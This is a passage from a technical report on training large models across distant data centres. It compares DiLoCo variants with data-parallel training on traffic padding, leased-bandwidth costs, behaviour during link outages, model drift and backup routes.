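Steady fragments are cheap to pad until a site needs a recovery transfer of 5 terabytes. As with the 10 Gbps encryptor described earlier, a 10 Gbps channel would need 5.6 hours to carry the copy alongside the normal exchanges. A 50 Gbps channel has 42 Gbps to spare and takes about 16 minutes, just within the one round that Decoupled DiLoCo allows. The operator can also leave the channel small and send the copy as a visible burst, or open a larger channel at fixed times:

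| Option | Padded rate | Overhead | Time to recover | Visible to an observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow recovery | 10 Gbps | 1.25 | 5.6 hours | Nothing new |
| Larger permanent channel | 50 Gbps | 6.25 | 16 minutes | Nothing new |
| Visible burst | 10 Gbps, plus the burst | 1.25 | Under 2 minutes | A 5-terabyte transfer in one direction |
| Larger channel for 1,000 seconds every six hours | 12 Gbps on average | 1.5 | 16 minutes, after a wait of up to six hours | The same increase every six hours |

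Slow recovery keeps the pattern hidden, but it leaves the returning site's chips idle for most of a working day, and the copied state is up to 20 rounds old when it arrives. Google's researchers limit recovery to one round so that a returning site is never more out of date than any other site can be. A developer who exceeded that limit would be using the method outside the conditions the researchers set.

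The larger permanent channel is almost entirely wasted in normal operation. Ten recoveries in 90 days would use it for less than three hours in total. Both directions need the extra capacity, since either site may fail. The scheduled channel avoids most of this waste, but sites have to wait and the operator still needs a link that can reach 50 Gbps.

A visible burst may be acceptable if failures are rare and the developer does not mind revealing both the failures and the size of the model's full state.

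Plain DiLoCo doesn't have this problem if the operator already keeps the 400 Gbps link full, because the recovery transfer replaces dummy data and takes under two minutes. If recovery must be both hidden and fast, the steady-fragment channel therefore saves a factor of 8 instead of 40.

### Cheaper partial measures

Sending fixed-size bursts at fixed times hides some of plain DiLoCo's details with much less dummy data than keeping the link full. If the sites exchange every 20 minutes, however many steps they have completed, and pad each burst to 2 terabytes, they send twice as much data as they would without padding. The gateways send the real data first, so training can resume after 20 seconds while the dummy data continues for another 20.

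An observer would still recognise DiLoCo-style training, but would learn only an upper limit on the size of the update. If a site slowed by a tenth, it would complete about 106 steps instead of 118, and the burst would still leave on time. The gateways could also keep sending bursts of dummy data during a failure or after the run ends.

Padding has to be large relative to a message to hide its size. In *Metadata privacy and obliviousness in distributed learning via a bulletin board*, Purim, Oliveira and de Souza (2026) padded messages to multiples of 1,024 bytes while training a small image model. This added about 2.8 kilobytes to 197 kilobytes of data per step, or 1.4%. Such padding hides small differences between messages but leaves their approximate size visible. For a 1-terabyte exchange, rounding up to the next kilobyte would hide practically nothing. Purim and colleagues also note that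 timing can reveal when a participant is active even if the contents are secret.

Random delays hide the pattern less well. If plain DiLoCo's sites wait between 0 and 120 seconds before each exchange, rounds become about 6% longer on average. An observer can still look for the shortest interval, which after 100 rounds will almost certainly be within 5 seconds of the true 1,020 seconds. The delays also don't change the size of the bursts. With overlap, short delays don't lengthen training, but an observer can average them out over many rounds.

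Filling the gaps with useful data reduces the waste without weakening the protection, as long as the total rate stays constant. In the 50 Gbps channel, copying a 5-terabyte checkpoint to the other site every hour would replace 11 Gbps of dummy data. The overhead, measured against all real traffic, would fall from 6.25 to 2.6. The gateways would send training updates first, then any recovery transfer, then backups, and would send dummy data only when nothing else was waiting.

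Filling spare capacity with backups and datasets works better for a small channel than for a large one. Filling the spare 42 Gbps completely would take about 450 terabytes of this data per day, and filling the gaps on the 400 Gbps link would take 4.2 petabytes. Without any padding, this data would have to be ready to send at all times, and total traffic would drop whenever it ran out.

### How IPsec does the padding

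Hopps's *RFC 9347* specifies the fixed-rate IPsec tunnel described in the first section. An older IPsec method could put only one packet into each padded packet, according to *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, the documentation for the open-source IPsec program strongSwan. The newer method combines small packets and splits large ones, which wastes much less of the tunnel's capacity. Its headers add 4.02% with the usual 1,500-byte packets and 0.65% with 9,000-byte packets, or 0.32 and 0.05 Gbps on top of the running example's 8 Gbps. Each tunnel works in one direction, so two sites need a pair. On lines that the operator does not fully control, the tunnel has to slow down when the network is congested. An observer can see these changes, but according to Hopps they reveal nothing about the traffic inside unless that traffic affects the congestion. The standard also allows rates that vary for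 other reasons, such as a timetable, but does not guarantee how much they hide.

### What long-distance capacity costs

Carriers lease long-distance capacity as wavelengths, separate colours of light on a shared fibre, usually at 100 or 400 Gbps. TeleGeography, a telecom research firm, publishes typical monthly prices. *European Bandwidth Market* (Parker, 2025) gives a median of $1,150 for 100 Gbps between Frankfurt and London, and 2.7 times as much for 400 Gbps. The same capacity can cost far more on less competitive routes. *Customers Are Consuming More Bandwidth Than Ever* (Boudreau, 2025) reports $12,000 for 100 Gbps between Miami and São Paulo and $32,272 between Johannesburg and London. The Johannesburg price is 5.9 times the price between London and New York, which is therefore about $5,500.

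For London to New York, 400 Gbps costs 3.8 times as much as 100, according to Schult (2026), in *400G*. The cost of padding the running example would then be roughly:

| Padded traffic | Capacity to lease | Frankfurt–London, per month | London–New York, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fragments, with room for recovery | 100 Gbps | $1,150 | $5,500 |
| Plain DiLoCo | 400 Gbps | $3,100 | $21,000 |
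| Data-parallel | 3 × 400 Gbps | $9,300 | $62,000 |

These sums are tiny next to the cost of the chips. Suppose the two sites have 20,000 GPUs between them and each costs $2 an hour. A 5.6-hour recovery that idles half of them costs about $110,000, far more than the extra capacity needed for a faster recovery. Slowing plain DiLoCo's tunnel from 400 to 152 Gbps would add about three days to the run and cost almost $3 million. On routes like these, the operator should nearly always buy the faster tunnel, even at an overhead of 50.

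The prices are for a single path between major hubs, without a backup. They exclude installation and the local line to the site, so a remote data centre may be much more expensive to connect. The lease may also outlast the training run. Lightyear, which helps businesses buy network services, says most circuits for company networks are quoted on 36-month terms. Schult expects 400 Gbps prices to fall by an average of 16% a year until 2032, to less than a third of their 2025 level.

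With dark fibre, the operator pays for the fibre and the equipment, so filling unused capacity adds little to the bill. Parker notes that the equipment is expensive to buy and that the customer needs its own experts to run it.

On the Frankfurt–London route, sending the padding over the public internet would be more expensive than leasing a wavelength. *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau, 2026) gives a median price of $0.08 per megabit per second each month for a 400 Gbps connection in the main US and European cities. That comes to $32,000 a month per site, about ten times the price of the whole leased wavelength. The operator would also have to use the congestion-controlled mode, which cannot guarantee a constant rate.

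### What padding never hides

No amount of dummy data hides that a link exists or where it ends. Sometimes an observer can learn the endpoints and capacity from news reports, without access to the cable. Telecom Ramblings' *Tuesday Roundup* (2026), for example, reported a deal for some 500 circuits of 400 Gbps each, about 200 terabits per second in total, between a data-centre site in Ellendale, North Dakota, and Chicago.

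With more than two sites, which links the operator pads can also reveal how the sites exchange data. Eight sites in a ring use eight links. To hide the ring, the operator would have to pad all 28 links between pairs of sites, and 20 of those would carry only dummy data.

Outages also remain visible despite the padding. Hopps recommends automatically shutting down a tunnel that keeps losing packets, so severe congestion can produce the same silence as a cut cable. The observer can time the interruption exactly but cannot tell from the silence whether the sites have stopped training.

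## What happens when the link slows or fails

When a cable is cut, traffic on the link stops, but the sites may still be training. Data-parallel training stops within one step of losing the link. Plain DiLoCo needs the link only at the end of each round, and sites in Decoupled DiLoCo can continue without it for hours, although some of their work may be wasted.

### Three events in the running example

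Suppose the link between sites A and B pauses for five seconds, drops to a tenth of its normal bandwidth, or fails for six hours. Six hours is enough time for 2,160 inner steps, or about 22 rounds.

The three DiLoCo methods use the 400 Gbps link of the running example. Data-parallel training gets 1,200 Gbps, because it could not keep up on less. Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo send one of 100 equal fragments at every step, with overlaps of five and two steps. Decoupled DiLoCo has a quorum of one, and its whole syncer is at site A. The results are calculations:

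| Method | Five-second pause | A tenth of the bandwidth | Six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | One step takes up to 5 s longer | Steps take 70 s instead of 10 | Both sites stop within one step |
| Plain DiLoCo | Usually no effect | Rounds take 1,200 s instead of 1,020 | Both sites stop at the end of the round |
| Streaming DiLoCo | No effect | No effect | Both sites stop after about 50 s |
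| Decoupled DiLoCo | No effect | No effect | Both sites keep training, but B is cut off from the syncer |

Data-parallel training uses the link for about two thirds of every step, so almost any disturbance delays it. In theory the sites could wait out the six hours and then finish the interrupted step, but the software may hang. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes a training job for a 70-billion-parameter model that used NCCL, Nvidia's standard communication software. The job stalled during brief link failures and hung when a failure outlasted the network hardware's attempts to resend the data. After a hang, an operator has to restart the job from its last saved checkpoint, and the job has to repeat the steps since then.

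With plain DiLoCo, a five-second pause at a random moment has a 2.5% chance of overlapping the 20-second exchange. In the six-hour outage, each site finishes its round and then waits. The sites lose between 5.7 and 6 hours, depending on how far into the round the cable broke. Their finished work stays in memory, so they can exchange it when the link returns.

Streaming DiLoCo handles small disturbances better than plain DiLoCo and long ones slightly worse. A fragment normally crosses the link in 0.2 seconds and has 50 seconds to arrive, so the link could slow to a fiftieth of its speed without making any site wait. But in the algorithm that Douillard and colleagues published, a site stops if the fragment hasn't arrived when the overlap ends. Plain DiLoCo trains for an average of 500 seconds into an outage before it stops, ten times as long as the 50-second overlap.

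In Decoupled DiLoCo, no site waits for a fragment. If the link becomes so slow that B's fragments miss the grace window, the syncer merges only A's. The chips stay busy, so the operator might not notice that B has stopped contributing.

### Why the blocking exchange is a weak moment

Plain DiLoCo uses the link only 2% of the time, but every chip at both sites sits idle while it does. A one-minute interruption at a random time delays training by about 3 seconds on average, because it usually falls between exchanges. If it begins just as an exchange begins, the delay is the full minute.

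The exchanges are also easy to predict. Someone who has watched a few rounds knows when the next burst is due, and could do about 20 times as much damage by timing an interruption to hit it as by interrupting at random. Koneputugodage and colleagues point out that the usual way of averaging across many sites can abort when a single link fails and then has to be repeated, so an interruption near the end of a burst can waste most of its 20 seconds.

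The same regularity is useful to the operator, who can schedule repairs or switch to another cable in the 1,000 seconds between exchanges.

Overlapping communication with computation removes most of this weakness. Streaming DiLoCo can tolerate 50 seconds of delay, so even a well-timed one-minute interruption holds up the sites by only about 10 seconds. A quorum helps when there are more than two sites. In plain DiLoCo with eight sites, one bad connection holds up all eight, while a syncer with a quorum of one continues with whichever sites it can reach.

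### Tests with dropped exchanges

In the first DiLoCo experiments, in 2023, Douillard and colleagues simulated failed exchanges by randomly dropping each site's outer gradient with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. A site whose exchange failed trained for another 500 steps from its own parameters and then tried again. Training became less stable, with brief jumps in perplexity, but even with a 50% chance of failure the final perplexity was only 2.1% worse than with perfect communication.

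The test with random failures is reasonable evidence that a site can rejoin after a six-hour outage. A site that misses four exchanges in a row trains alone for 2,500 steps, more than the 2,160 it would train during the outage in the running example. At a drop rate of 50%, with eight sites and 128 rounds as in the main experiment, this should have happened about 30 times.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what happens when the cable between two sites is cut. On average, half of its eight sites took part in each exchange, so a site that had been cut off returned to a model that the others had kept synchronized. The models were also very small by today's standards.

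Koneputugodage and colleagues simulated slow links with a 5% rate of communication failures. DiLoCo lost computing time at every bandwidth simulated because its exchange had to restart after a failure. Their gossip method instead mixed the models less thoroughly when an exchange failed, and the version with only pairwise exchanges lost no computing time to the failures. The simulation measured how busy the chips were and did not train models with failing links. The researchers say that delays affecting many sites at once remain a challenge, and with two sites, neither has another partner available.

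*Agora* describes a real training run of an 8-billion-parameter model over the internet, which used a similarly tolerant exchange. The copies averaged a different 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, and the exchange finished even if some copies failed to send or receive their part. If a copy missed an exchange, that 5% was next due for averaging 400 steps later, while the other 95% stayed on schedule.

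### How far two isolated sites drift apart

A link failure can partition the network, splitting the sites into groups that cannot reach each other. If the groups keep training, their models drift apart. *AutoLoCo* (2026) measures this drift by how far the sites' models have moved from their last shared parameters and how much of that movement remains after averaging.

Koneputugodage and colleagues derive a limit on the disagreement for a simplified optimizer. The squared distance between sites grows in proportion to H, so the distance itself grows with the square root of H. Their measurements on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and eight sites fit this rule remarkably well:

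| H | Largest distance from the average model | Square-root rule, starting from H = 100 | Perplexity after 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 18.65 |
| 500 | 148.1 | 146 | 22.67 |
| 1,000 | 204.2 | 207 | 28.17 |

If the rule also holds for the running example, the two sites would be about 4.6 times as far apart after 2,160 steps as after a normal round. The limit also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, so an outage near the end of a run should do less harm than one near the beginning.

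Perplexity rises much more in the table than in the 2023 experiments, where it rose only 2.9% between H = 50 and H = 1,000, but the two sets of runs are not directly comparable. The 2023 runs continued from a normally trained model, while the newer ones started from scratch and trained for about 19,000 steps, so at H = 1,000 they exchanged updates only 19 times.

Model size may matter too. Koneputugodage and colleagues found that H = 1,000 did little harm to a model with 160 million parameters but clearly hurt one with 600 million. Charles and colleagues had found that larger models tolerate long rounds better, but they tested H only up to 300.

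Every round was long in these experiments, but an outage produces one long round among thousands of normal ones. The model then has the rest of the run to recover, so the damage should be much smaller than in the table. Merging two large models after 2,160 separate steps would still be risky without checking the result. The operator can merge a copy first, measure its loss on some test text, and keep the better original if the merged model is worse.

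### Simulated failures of up to 2.4 million chips

Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo are the most extensive evidence on failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* assumes that each chip fails once a year on average, so a system with 1.2 million chips would have a failure every 26 seconds.

A simulator generated a list of chip failures and recoveries. When a chip failed, the simulator removed the whole group of chips around it and returned the group after a random delay. The researchers then trained real models on thousands of chips, following the list exactly and using smaller batches while simulated chips were unavailable.

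They compared the method with two kinds of data-parallel training. The elastic kind continues with fewer chips after a failure, but everyone has to pause while it reorganises. The other kind cannot continue until the failed chips are working again. The table shows the goodput, the share of allocated computing time spent on useful steps:

| Simulated chips | Data-parallel, not elastic | Data-parallel, elastic | Decoupled, 2 sites | Decoupled, 8 sites | Decoupled, 16 sites |
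|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 54% | 80% | 86% |

Douillard's announcement compares 88% with 27%. The comparison with elastic training, 88% against 58%, is fairer because Google already trains Gemini that way. With only two sites, the advantage shrinks to 12 percentage points because each failure interrupts half the chips.

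The failures hardly affected quality. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens with eight sites and 1.2 million simulated chips, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for data-parallel training without failures. A mixture-of-experts model gave similar results. After further training on instructions, the model from the run with failures scored 28.7 on school mathematics, between the data-parallel model and the DiLoCo model trained without failures.

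Google also measured goodput in the test that showed the need for a grace window, which used two generations of chips. The slowest sites were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. Goodput was 84% when the syncer waited for all eight sites and 100% with a quorum of one. It was still 100% without the grace window, even though the models were much worse. High goodput therefore shows that the chips are training, but not that their work improves the shared model.

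The failure simulations removed chips but left the links intact, so they did not test a cut cable. A site without working chips stops training, and its parameters are only out of date when it returns. A site that has lost its link can keep training, so its goodput stays at 100% while its model diverges from the others. According to Douillard, Google also removed entire sites and brought them back. That is closer to the six-hour outage, but it still doesn't produce two models that have trained separately.

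Testing chip failures first was reasonable. In a training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta, GPU memory alone caused 22.9% of interruptions, while network switches and cables caused 5.3%. However, that job did not depend on a long-distance cable.

### Which side should continue

Google's researchers compare the problem to the CAP theorem, a result about databases spread over several machines. When the network splits, such a database can either stop accepting changes on at least one side or let the two sides hold different data. Data-parallel training stops, while Decoupled DiLoCo lets copies of the model differ somewhat so that training can continue.

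In the running example, what happens next depends on where the syncer is. If the whole syncer is at site A, that site still has its quorum of one and keeps receiving merged fragments, although it is the only contributor. B trains without corrections. If A lost power, B would still have a working copy of the model but no syncer, so the operator should keep a recent copy of the syncer's state at B.

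Placing a syncer shard at each site is less robust against this failure, because the shards have to average their fragments over the broken link. Neither site would receive updates unless the system rearranged the shards. Google runs the shards on ordinary processors because those rarely fail, but that doesn't help when the link itself is down. If each shard instead continued as if the other site had gone, each would apply outer steps to its own version of the model, and the operator would have two separate training runs.

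A higher quorum would not help two sites. If the syncer requires both, every outage stops the merging, and if it requires only one, either site can take charge on its own. The usual solution is to add a small third machine elsewhere, which each site can reach by a separate route, and decide by majority vote. The third machine handles almost no data, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. With eight sites, the problem is much smaller because a single cut usually isolates one site and the other seven can continue together.

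### Bringing the isolated site back

After a short interruption, the normal cycle of fragments brings B up to date. After a six-hour interruption, the same cycle could do serious damage, because Decoupled DiLoCo gives more weight to a site that has processed more tokens since its last update. B has trained for at least 2,160 steps since its last update and A for 100, so B's version would make up about 96% of the first merged fragment. The other fragments of the shared model would still be A's. The 96% is calculated from the published formula, which Google designed for sites that differ moderately in speed.

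Before reconnecting B, the operator therefore has to decide how much of its work to keep. If the syncer has kept updating the model at A, the simplest choice is to discard B's work and bring B up to date with a recovery transfer. This is safe, and it is unavoidable if B has restarted and lost its optimizer state, but on a 10 Gbps link the transfer would take almost as long as the outage.

If B kept training throughout, a method that sends no extra data over the link might work. The syncer could set B's weight to zero for one round and send B the new fragments as usual. B would then have the shared parameters and its own recent optimizer state. Google's syncer already gives absent sites a weight of zero, but it is an open question whether training stays stable when the optimizer state comes from a model that has drifted this far.

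With plain DiLoCo, the sites can also keep training past the end of the round if the software allows it. Neither site applies an outer step during the outage, so both keep the same starting point. They can treat the whole outage as one round of more than 2,000 steps and exchange a normal 1-terabyte outer gradient afterwards. This saves the most work if the merged model turns out well.

*Prime Collective Communications Library* (2025) explains that when exchanges run in the background, a site may join the run while one is in progress. The site then needs the result of that exchange as well as the current shared parameters, or its next update will not match the other sites'.

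### Data-parallel training can survive failures too

Data-parallel training can continue elsewhere when one part fails. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes a system at Meta with 12 copies of the model, each on 8,192 GPUs, spread over four nearby buildings. At this scale, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting everything after a failure takes about 10 minutes, so ordinary training would be productive only 44% of the time.

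In Meta's system, only the affected copy restarts:

1. If a copy does not respond for 60 seconds, the others drop it and repeat the step if necessary.
2. They continue training with a smaller batch while the failed copy restarts.
3. The returning copy fetches the parameters and optimizer state from a healthy one, which meanwhile trains the next step.
4. At the end of that step, the returning copy contributes a gradient of zero. It receives the same total as everyone else, applies it, and is up to date.

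Meta reports a total stall of about three minutes per failure, which raises productive time from 44% to 80%. In the test with 98,000 GPUs, dropping a copy took about three minutes, and bringing it back added another 100 seconds of waiting. The reported total is consistent with these measurements only if two problems that added 45 seconds each are fixed. The researchers had found solutions for both but had not yet repeated the test. With the measured delays, productive time would be about 72%, still a large improvement.

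In smaller tests on 256 GPUs, the researchers removed up to three copies at a time for as long as 4,000 steps. The loss fluctuated for a while, but the final models were about as good as those from undisturbed training.

Meta built the system for neighbouring buildings and tested it by stopping copies, not by cutting cables. The same approach would still help in the six-hour outage. After a minute, site A would drop site B and continue alone with half the batch. Site B would stop, or work on something else, and fetch A's state when the link returned. With only one version of the model, there would be no drift.

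The next table estimates the cost of the lost computing time, using the earlier assumption of 20,000 GPUs at $2 an hour:

| Method | During the outage | Value of the lost computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel | Both sites stop | $240,000, plus any repeated steps |
| Plain DiLoCo, waiting | Both sites stop at the end of the round | $229,000 to $240,000 |
| Streaming DiLoCo | Both sites stop after 50 s | $239,000 |
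| Fault-tolerant data-parallel | One site continues | About $120,000 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, B's work discarded | Both sites continue | $120,000 |
| Plain DiLoCo, continuing past the round | Both sites continue | Between nothing and $120,000, depending on the merge |

Rare exchanges alone do not protect a run from a long outage. Plain and Streaming DiLoCo lose about twice as much as fault-tolerant data-parallel training unless their software lets one site continue without the other. Low-communication training has a clearer advantage when the link is slow but working, and when the reduced traffic makes a second link affordable.

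### Spare routes

A backup link for data-parallel training has to be nearly as fast as the main one, and would cost about $62,000 a month at the London–New York prices used for padding. For steady DiLoCo fragments, a spare 100 Gbps line at $5,500 a month is enough, even with a fast recovery. Preventing one six-hour outage that would have cost $120,000 would cover nearly two years of rent on that line.

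Low data rates also widen the choice of routes. Few places have two separate paths that can each carry more than a terabit per second, but DiLoCo can use existing connections between data centres, as Google's 12-billion-parameter run did. With 4-bit values, the running example needs only 2 Gbps, so the backup could be an encrypted tunnel over the public internet. Plain DiLoCo would work poorly at 2 Gbps because its 4-bit exchange would take 1,000 seconds and halve the speed of training.

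A spare route helps only if the network switches to it in time. In *ScaleAcross*, Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) built a software imitation of two connected data centres and broke one of the paths between them. With the default settings of BGP, the protocol routers use to share routes, traffic took about 180 seconds to move to another path because the routers waited that long before treating a silent neighbour as lost. With an additional protocol that checked the connection every 10 milliseconds, traffic moved in 110 milliseconds. The researchers measured this with simple test messages rather than training traffic.

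A delay of 180 seconds would stop ordinary data-parallel training for 18 steps. In Meta's system, the 60-second limit would expire first, so the sites would drop each other even though a working route was available. Streaming DiLoCo would wait for about 130 seconds, and Decoupled DiLoCo would not wait at all. A delay of 110 milliseconds would not noticeably slow any of the methods.

Lines from different carriers can fail together because they often share a duct, a bridge or the last stretch into a building, where one excavator can cut both. Suppose each line is out of service for 0.1% of the year, or about nine hours. If the failures are independent, both lines are down together for about 30 seconds a year. If a third of the outages happen in a shared duct, both are down together for almost three hours. Buying more bandwidth does not reduce this risk. The operator has to compare maps of the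 actual cable routes and have the carriers commit to keeping them apart. The two lines should also end in separate encryptors with separate power supplies.
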